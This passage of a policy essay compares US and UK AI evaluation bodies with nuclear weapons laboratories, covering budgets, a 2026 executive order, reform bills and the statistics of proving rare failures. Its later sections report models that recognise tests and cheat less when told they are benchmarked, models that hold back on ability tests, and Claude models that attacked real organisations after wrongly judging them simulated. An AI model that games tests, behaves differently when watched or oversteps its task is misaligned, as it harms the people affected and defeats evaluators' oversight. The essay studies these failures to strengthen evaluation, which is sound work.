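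UK AISI can't compel developers to do anything either, but it seems to get more done than CAISI. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The reports may understate CAISI's work, because companies probably wouldn't publish what classified tests found. UK AISI is also better connected to the rest of its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

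### $15 million and $3.28 billion

According to Miller, the weapons agency's current budget for research, testing and engineering is $3.28 billion. That is nearly 220 times CAISI's $15 million, but the two budgets pay for different things.

Much of the nuclear money pays for the ignition laser, X-ray machines, supercomputers and plutonium experiments that replace a test the laboratories are not allowed to carry out. An AI evaluator needs none of these because it can run the actual model. The nuclear budget also keeps weapons designers in practice, whereas AI companies pay to train both their models and their researchers, and do most of the testing themselves. The two figures differ in scope. The $3.28 billion excludes weapons inspections, which NNSA pays for separately, and CAISI's $15 million excludes whatever the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies spend on testing AI.

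The cost of CAISI's task is therefore a better guide than the ratio to how much money it should have. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a thorough, continuing audit of one frontier company would cost several million dollars a year. At $3 million each, audits of five companies would use up CAISI's entire budget, leaving nothing for Chinese models, new tests or guidance.

| | Weapons laboratories | CAISI | UK AISI |
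|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Private contractors at government-owned sites | Commerce Department, through NIST | Science and technology department |
| Money a year | $3.28 billion for the whole programme's research, testing and engineering | About $15 million | About $80–90 million |
| Claim on the evidence | Legal right to weapons and test data | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
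| What happens to its conclusions | Directors' letters reach the President unaltered | Nobody has to act on them or pass them on | Developers need not follow them |

### An order, a ban and an unpublished framework

In spring 2026 it was unclear which part of the American government would be in charge of testing AI models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on 4 May that the National Cyber Director's office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local government. The next day CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which built on earlier ones, and said that Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact. A software industry group called CAISI the "right institutional home" for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate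 Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website without explanation.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only one of the parties they must consult. The NSA's director then decides which models have crossed the threshold. Developers who take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners".

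The order covers only hacking, so the new process excludes biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI also studies. A laboratory trial with novices could easily take longer than 30 days.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they implemented the order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the story in a letter asking two White House officials to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing research altogether.

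CAISI continued to publish after June. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 (both from the Chinese company Z.ai), a joint exercise with UK AISI, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Its draft guidance on uplift studies is open for comment until February 2027. But the only individual models named in the list for those months are Chinese. Most likely, CAISI can still publish its methods and its findings about foreign models, while its findings about new American models mostly stay inside the government.

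On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a paper for the think tank Third Way, says that in practice the order suspended access worldwide. Another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the ban, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but drew a very different response. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had made the model safe enough.

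A weapons laboratory would normally open a significant finding investigation before anyone withdrew a warhead. The officials who acted against Anthropic may have believed that the danger was too urgent to wait for an investigation. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether the officials were responding to a serious weakness or trying to damage a company they disliked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the second is possible.

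The agencies finished their testing framework by the August deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that it was still secret on 10 September. That month, after a lawsuit, the government reached an agreement on documents with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group. The government has since declined to produce the main documents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information).

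The government calls the framework voluntary, and Just Security argues that the President could not have imposed compulsory licensing without a law to support it. Critics see it as licensing in practice, as in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers have a strong reason to take part after seeing the government take a rival's models off the market. But applicants in a licensing system would normally know what they have to prove. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but there seems to be less reason for secrecy about the rules for choosing models, settling disagreements and reporting results.

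### Testing somebody else's property

The US government owns every warhead in the stockpile, along with the design files, the codes and the old test data. Congress can therefore order one laboratory to share them with the other. A frontier model belongs to the company that trained it, and an evaluator needs the company's permission to test it before release. Sexton warns that companies can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time. Even if they continue, neither they nor federal agencies are legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

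The government can also have power over a model without good evidence about it. In June it could force Fable 5 off the market, but it had no comparable power to make Anthropic submit the model for testing first. A regulator in that position is likely to act late and on whatever information happens to reach it.

An evaluator can test a model on the company's servers or on its own copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it uses the company's servers, the company may be able to see the tasks and could train later models on them, even by accident. If it has a copy of the weights, it can work in private and try extra training to draw out hidden abilities, but it needs powerful computers and must guard a file that competitors and foreign spies would like to steal. A laboratory with classified computers is used to these demands, while a small office in a civilian agency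 would have to build or borrow the facilities.

CAISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models such as China's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, so no developer can object to what it publishes about them. This probably helps to explain why its public assessments are mostly of Chinese models. As a result, the public learns more from CAISI about open-weight models than about those it has agreements to see early.

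Relying on goodwill can also influence an evaluator without anyone intending it. Suppose CAISI published a damaging report and the developer's next model arrived two weeks late, with fewer documents than promised. CAISI could hardly prove that this was a reprisal, but its staff would remember it when they wrote the next report. The weapons laboratories depend on the government that pays them, while CAISI depends on both the government and the companies it tests. Those companies are not necessarily hostile to testing, and OpenAI has publicly asked for more money for CAISI, but a developer that wants a well-funded evaluator can still dislike a particular finding.

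### AI tests at the national laboratories

The national laboratories already test AI, mostly where they have knowledge or equipment that nobody else has. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it and NNSA had built a classifier to distinguish harmless conversations about nuclear technology from worrying ones. A company can't make this distinction well alone, because the people who know which questions are worrying can't tell the company why they are.

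In July 2026 Livermore and the Energy Department released Stormbreaker, a system for testing language models and AI agents in simulated power networks and other industrial control systems. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that an ordinary benchmark gives different models the same fixed tasks, so it varies only the model. An agent's performance also depends on its instructions, its tools and the network it is working in. Stormbreaker lets a tester change one of these while holding the others constant. If an agent fails to enter a simulated substation, for example, the tester can give it a better tool and see whether it then succeeds.

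Stormbreaker's other method is to make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. This would help anyone trying to calculate a margin, because it looks for the point of failure instead of giving a score on a fixed set of tasks. At least for power networks, it also avoids the shortage of hard tasks that METR encountered with Mythos 5. The Energy Department is offering the system to utilities, grid operators and other laboratories, but its announcement gives no results for any model.

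These projects show that the laboratories can build good tests in fields they know well, but not that they could judge a frontier model as a whole. Weapons physicists have no special knowledge of how a model might deceive its testers, or of whether extra training would restore an ability its developer had tried to remove.

### Moving evaluation to the Energy Department

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an evaluation programme in the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would ban developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. In 2026 some members of the House science committee also discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department, according to Transformer.

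The Energy Department has cleared staff, secure buildings, very large computers and laboratories that can pay more than the civil service does. These are the things CAISI most obviously lacks. The department's weapons laboratories have also long put their disagreements with each other in writing. A White House would find it harder to disrupt an evaluator inside one of these laboratories by removing a single official.

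However, the department has its own interest in AI. It has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and its laboratories want better models for their research, so an evaluator there might hesitate to offend a supplier. AI testing would also have to compete with weapons work, which has priority for the laboratories' best people and machines. Moving the testing there would disrupt the one federal team that already knows the subject, and specialists who can earn far more at a developer might not follow their jobs to New Mexico.

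The weapons laboratories' habit of secrecy would also be a problem for AI evaluators if they copied it. Most of the laboratories' results have to stay classified, but many findings about AI models don't, and companies that build products on a model need to know its weaknesses.

### Keeping it at Commerce

Most of the recent bills would leave evaluation in the Commerce Department. The most modest, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's current functions into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the maximum House rules allowed. It would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

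Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* described three bigger proposals that were before Congress by early that month. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to others. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, by which time developers will probably have released several new generations of models.

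Staying at Commerce would keep CAISI's staff together and preserve its relations with developers. Sexton adds that the department already runs export controls, including those on advanced chips, so the power to block a model's release would fit with its other work. He wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, slightly more than UK AISI seems to get.

The objection to housing CAISI in the Commerce Department is that the department exists to help American business. CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. An official who promotes American models abroad may find it awkward to report that one of them is dangerous. The weapons laboratories have a similar difficulty, since they assess weapons they are proud of, but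 unlike CAISI they have a law that protects their assessment letters and funds a rival to challenge them.

Sexton also concedes that a White House with the power to block releases could be tempted to use it for reasons other than safety, and that government agencies can take years over a decision, while developers release new frontier models within months. A law could reduce both problems by giving the director a fixed term, setting a deadline for each test and requiring written reasons for every decision. Whether Congress includes such provisions matters more than which department it chooses, because without them an evaluator in the Energy Department could be as easy to ignore as the one in Commerce is now.

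### Examiners inside the companies

Another model is bank supervision, in which the Federal Reserve assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest American banks. *The Frontier Scenario*, a work of fiction by the campaigning group Americans for Responsible Innovation, depicts the same arrangement at an invented developer, Unicorn AI.

In the story, 10 to 12 federal examiners work at the company all year. They read its internal test results and its records of who raised which concerns, but don't take part in product decisions. Because they are always there, they notice when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two. The company also reports every quarter how much of its research is done by AI, and the examiners make their own estimate so that the government can compare the two.

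A different team, from a national laboratory, tests the model itself. The company gives notice 45 days before it plans to use a new model internally. The testers then have 30 days to test a version without safeguards, on a government-controlled system, with tasks the company has never seen. They get the model further on hacking tasks than the company did, which puts it over a threshold that the company had judged it to be just below. The company has seven days to respond and stops using the model internally while it makes changes.

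Separating the two jobs is a good idea because examiners who know a company well are most likely to spot a change in its habits, and testers who move between companies are most likely to notice that one company's methods are weak. The deadline also prevents the government from delaying a model indefinitely by failing to finish the tests.

The story leaves out the main danger, which is that examiners who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook or hope to work for the company. Close supervision can also find problems without getting them fixed. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but had not made it correct them quickly enough. The dispute over hacking in the scenario also never becomes public, so outsiders would have to trust that the examiners had been firm.

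Examiners are also expensive. The imaginary system has twelve companies, including Unicorn, and giving each one a team of 10 to 12 people would take 120 to 144 examiners. If each examiner cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $30 million to $36 million a year, at least twice CAISI's present budget, excluding the cost of testing models.

### Assessors outside both government and the companies

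The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given much of the checking to government-licensed private firms, called independent verification organisations. According to Sexton, a firm that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Supporters say that private firms would work faster than a government agency and be further from the White House. But the developers would pay the firms, which would give the firms a reason to be lenient to keep their contracts. A cabinet member would still make the final decision, and the bill would not require anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether it was safe enough.

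Changing who pays assessors would help make them more independent of developers. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that developers either evaluate their own models or choose the firms that do. It proposes a body that would accredit and fund assessors. If developers paid into a common fund and that body assigned the work, no assessor would lose a customer by reporting a problem.

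Its other proposal, published in October, addresses a flaw in Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The Federation wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and they take no money from AI developers. The extra step would require more time and money, and the agencies would still make the final decision.

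These centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The Federation counts their existing working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would help the centres start quickly, but would be less helpful when a centre has to tell a regular customer that a classified benchmark measures the wrong thing. Livermore or Los Alamos could do the same work with cleared staff and its own computers, and its main sponsor would be the Energy Department.

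## Where AI models differ from nuclear weapons as objects of testing

Even with plenty of money and a legal right to test, an AI evaluator would be testing something very unlike a warhead. A warhead has one use, its design changes over decades, and the laboratories mostly have to show that it will work. An AI evaluator has to show that a model won't do harm, and the model may recognise the test, go out of date within months and be used in ways nobody planned. Most of these differences only mean that evaluators have to adapt the laboratories' methods. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is a more serious problem because evaluators can't assume, as the laboratories always could, that the object doesn't respond to being tested.

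### Always and never

The laboratories need a nuclear weapon to always work when the President orders its use and never explode otherwise. Weaver calls this the "Always/Never" problem in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. One successful explosion shows that a weapon can work, but years without an accidental explosion don't prove that one can't happen. The two aims also conflict, because each added safety switch is another part that could fail when the military wants the weapon to work. The Army resisted extra switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason. AI developers have a similar conflict, since a filter that blocks more dangerous requests usually blocks more legitimate ones too.

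For most AI safety claims, the standard against accidental detonation is therefore a closer precedent than the annual assessment of whether weapons will work. Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set the limits in 1968, and according to Weaver they are essentially the same today:

| Situation | Highest acceptable chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | One in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
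| An accident, such as a crash or fire | One in a million per accident |
| The conventional explosive goes off at a single point | One in a million |

*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) counts a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT as a failure.

Walske's limits also ended confusion over units. Before 1968, some agencies calculated the chance of an explosion assuming that an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. Nobody could be sure whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. AI evaluators likewise need to state whether a failure rate is per use or per week, for example. If people use a model 100 million times a week, a failure rate of one in a million per use allows 100 failures a week.

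### Why trials could not show one in a million

Soon after Walske set his limits, a new safety group at Sandia concluded that nobody could show from experience that a weapon met them. Too few weapons had been in accidents, and the range of possible accidents was too wide.

The arithmetic used earlier for a run of successful explosive tests reduces to a simple rule when the number of trials is large. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. To show that it is probably below one in a million, a tester needs three million.

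Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the same arithmetic, that record rules out only a chance above about 9 per cent per accident, roughly 90,000 times Walske's limit. The true figure should be higher still, because in several of the early accidents the nuclear material was not inside the weapon. Some of the accidents also came very close to causing a nuclear explosion. In 1961 a bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. On one of them, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms, and only a low-voltage switch prevented an explosion. After accidents in that era, military spokesmen still described a nuclear explosion as essentially impossible.

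The Sandia group stopped estimating the odds from past accidents and began studying how parts behaved when they were burned or crushed. The results shocked even the safety engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group filled a room with burned boards to show managers and visiting officials.

Engineers then redesigned the weapons around a few physical principles. Barriers keep stray energy away from the parts that could start an explosion. The arming signal is a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. In a fire, a vital part fails permanently before the barriers do. Wolfgang compares this to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which melts long before the steel around it. Engineers can study each feature separately using simulations and physical tests, so they can expect it to work even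 in an accident nobody imagined.

They also combine safety systems. If two independent systems each fail once in a thousand times, both will fail together once in a million. Confirming the one-in-a-thousand rate takes about 3,000 trials of each system without a failure, while confirming a one-in-a-million rate for a single system would take about three million. Wolfgang says that verifying a single one-in-a-million system would require tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, which is fewer than the 3/*n* rule implies but still more than the factories would ever make.

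The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Under the formula used earlier for two review teams, a correlation of 0.01 would make both systems fail about 11 times in a million. Weaver accepts that independence gets harder to achieve as weapons get more complex. He and Wolfgang wrote as Sandia engineers. They were confident that current weapons meet the limits, but outsiders can't check this. Still, their reasoning is public, so a critic can ask what two supposedly independent systems have in common.

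### Safety features an AI evaluator could test

AI developers also use several layers of protection. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its conversations with classifiers and watch for suspicious accounts. Measuring each layer's failure rate separately and multiplying the results would probably greatly underestimate the chance that all of them fail. Unlike a fire, a determined attacker searches for the weakest layer, and a request that gets past one layer may get past the next for the same reason.

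A weapon's arming signal can be unlike anything that occurs by accident, but a language model has no such signal, since a medical researcher and a poisoner can type the same question. Developers can reduce the problem by checking who the customer is. They already offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, share an underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

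Isolation carries over to AI models much better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cyber tests. The instructions said the models were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests, leaving them connected to the internet. An engineer could have checked that connection without knowing how the model worked. A tested barrier is stronger evidence of safety than a model's good behaviour, so evaluators should rely on such barriers wherever they can.

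Developers might also change how a model is trained to limit its chemical and biological abilities, as Feakins and colleagues suggest. That would be the closest equivalent to a warhead part that stops working in a fire, although an evaluator would have to check whether further training or a search tool restored those abilities. Most of a model's behaviour has no such feature to examine, and no theory like the physics behind a weapons code. The comparison with nuclear weapons still holds when the aim is to prove the absence of harm rather than to prove function. But this change of aim means that an AI safety argument should rest on tested barriers as far as possible, and that claims resting on trials alone should be much more modest.

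### When the model suspects a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 per cent of cases in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The figure appears in a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

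The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. A model can consider the possibility that it is in a test without believing it, and a model that does believe it may still act as it would have anyway. The figure also covers only tests, so evaluators need to know how often the same thought comes up in ordinary tasks. If it came up in 95 per cent of them, the model would be poor at telling the two apart, and its suspicions would do little to distort the results. If it came up in 1 per cent, the model could easily behave one way in tests and another way at work.

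Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to an effect. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how much awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the evidence connected that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. Suspecting a test may have made the model behave better, worse or just differently.

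Experiments that change what the model is told give clearer evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment using a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 per cent of attempts to 7. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57 per cent to 53. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 may cheat in more than 34 per cent of attempts in real use, because it could have partly recognised the unlabelled version as a test.

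OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction when they studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models made good decisions less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct or false. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

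The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because the sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed both that there was a test and what it measured. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on what it infers the tester wants than on whether it infers that it is being tested. Either way, evaluators can't correct for the problem by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

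### Bad behaviour counts for more than good behaviour

A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. In UK AISI's cyber incident, mentioned earlier, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its task that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model frequently reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results with other companies' models.

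One recommendation is that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that attacks whenever it concludes that nobody is real is dangerous in the real world. An evaluator also learns more from harmful behaviour in a test, which shows that the model will act that way under some conditions, than from good behaviour, which may depend on the test.

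This problem affects tests of ability less. A model that completes a difficult hacking task can do it, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Only a poor score is ambiguous, because the model may have held back.

Inspecting a model's internal workings might help, though current methods give only a rough answer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that separated test questions from ordinary ones in each of the six freely available models they studied. Given a random question of each kind, the pattern at the best point in each network would correctly identify which was the test more than 70 per cent of the time. The models almost never mentioned a test, and at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The internal pattern was also a poor predictor of which questions would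 lead a model to mention a test.

An evaluator who reads only a model's answers could easily conclude that the model had not detected the test. The internal pattern is not a reliable sign of detection either, because the test questions came from published benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real users' chats, so the pattern may partly reflect a difference in style. The models studied were also much smaller than frontier models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being tested. That decision is like a laboratory director reporting that the available tools are inadequate.

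The weapons laboratories can't help much with the problem of models that behave differently when tested. Inspectors who take a warhead apart may worry that it differs from others in the stockpile, but not that it is reacting to the inspection. The best remedy is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. A government evaluator could ask every developer for a comparison of tests with real use. For a new model, the comparison has to begin with use inside the company, because the public hasn't used the model yet.

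### Findings that expire

The laboratories mostly refurbish old designs, so they have plenty of time to study each one. Even urgent changes are slow. Weaver reports that only half the weapons in the stockpile had the redesigned safety features in 1990, more than two decades after Sandia first recommended them.

By contrast, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems in two years, or more than one a month. A finding can go out of date in less than a month. Four days before Fable 5.2 came out, peralice reported that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

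Giving an existing model new tools can also change its abilities. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary, notes that search and code-running tools make AI agents more useful for designing biological material. Refurbishing a warhead can also change how it works, but the laboratory knows about every refurbishment in advance. AI evaluators may not learn about a new tool until it is announced publicly.

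Small steps between models can hide a large total change. In one exercise that Mowshowitz describes, teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders roughly estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached Anthropic's next biological threshold, but he asked what result would have counted as reaching it and doubted that the method would give warning before a model did.

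Evaluators can't establish a new model's failure rate just by pooling its test results with those of earlier models. Suppose that ten successive models each complete 300 trials without a failure. The 3,000 trials together suggest that the average failure rate is below 0.1 per cent, but the newest model could still fail 1 per cent of the time. The laboratories can use results from the 1980s because the weapons have hardly changed since, whereas an AI evaluator has to show that an old result still applies.

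One advantage of fast change is that an AI evaluator can find out within months whether a prediction was right and improve the next test, while a weapons designer may retire without learning whether a prediction about ageing was right. AI models change too quickly for evaluators to follow the laboratories' schedule, but evaluators can still use the laboratories' methods if they reassess whenever a new model or tool appears.

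### Danger before release

Governments have mostly thought about testing AI models before public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that this is too late. Testing before sale works well for cars, toys and medical devices because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can, as soon as it exists, endanger people who never use it.

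METR gives three reasons an AI model can be dangerous before its release. Someone could steal the model from the developer. An employee could misuse it in secret. Or, while the company is training the model or using it for research, the model could pursue aims that nobody intended. A test just before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late to prevent harm that the model has already done inside the company.

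Nuclear practice supports METR's argument. A warhead has to be safe from assembly to retirement, so the laboratories assess whether a fire could set it off before it goes aboard a submarine. Theft of a model is in one way worse than theft of a warhead, because the thief can copy the model as many times as they like. METR points out that a developer can end public misuse by withdrawing a model, but the risk of theft continues for as long as the file exists, even if nobody trains the model further.

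In early 2025 this was mostly a prediction. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was involved in one of the four break-ins that Anthropic has disclosed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught several recent incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do that work itself, so it stands to gain from the proposal, but the timing of the incidents supports its argument.

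METR still wants tests before release, because they can prevent many harms by outsiders. It recommends adding earlier tests, forecasts of the next model's abilities, better security, monitoring inside the company and stronger protection for whistleblowers. At a minimum, a developer should test for dangerous abilities before its own staff use a model widely. Some of this has begun. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, has a section on the review of a model before internal use.

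The main obstacle for a government evaluator is that developers own the models and decide when to share them. The American framework provides for access up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, but that access may begin long after the developer's staff started working with the model. Tests can also cause harm, as the UK's AI Security Institute discovered. By 1 October, it had begun to monitor tests as they ran and had resumed most of its evaluations. Evaluators must have their own safety precautions in place before the first test, as they would for work on a live warhead.

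### What three million trials would prove

AI evaluators have some advantages that weapons laboratories lack. They can test a thousand copies of a model at once, restore a copy to its starting point after each trial, and change one word of an instruction to see the effect. They can also examine the network's internal activity while it runs, though they may not fully understand what they see.

They can also search millions of old records. Anthropic first looked for break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It later discovered that the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and found a fourth case among them. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious. No weapons laboratory can re-examine half a century of accidents in that way. But Anthropic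 designed the searches and used its own model for much of the reading, so an outside evaluator should repeat at least part of the work.

No weapons programme could carry out three million trials, but evaluators of AI models could do so for short tasks. At 10 cents each, the trials would cost $300,000. Long tasks for agents might cost $10 each, which would bring the total to $30 million, twice CAISI's annual budget. A single failure would also weaken the result. In 300 trials, it would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 per cent, the limit with no failures, to about 1.6 per cent.

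The larger difficulty is making the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the model. For example, evaluators who test 300 typical requests would learn little about how the model would respond to a criminal who tries 300 unusual ones until something works.

Evaluation awareness makes this harder, because a trial can resemble real use in every way the evaluator thought of and still look like a test to the model. Suppose, pessimistically, that a trial doesn't count if the model considers that it may be in a test, and that this happens in 96 per cent of trials. Of 300 clean trials, only 12 would then count, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 22 per cent. Of three million, 120,000 would count, and the limit would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000. These figures also assume that the remaining 4 per cent of trials are typical of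 real use, but they may be the oddest tasks in the set. If in every trial the model considered that it might be in a test, no number of trials would set an upper limit.

The real situation is probably better than that, because a model that considers that it might be in a test often behaves normally anyway, but the evaluator can't tell from the trials how much better. More trials would make the calculated limit look more precise without making the sample more representative. An evaluator with money left after the first few thousand trials should spend it on comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, and on barriers that work however the model behaves.
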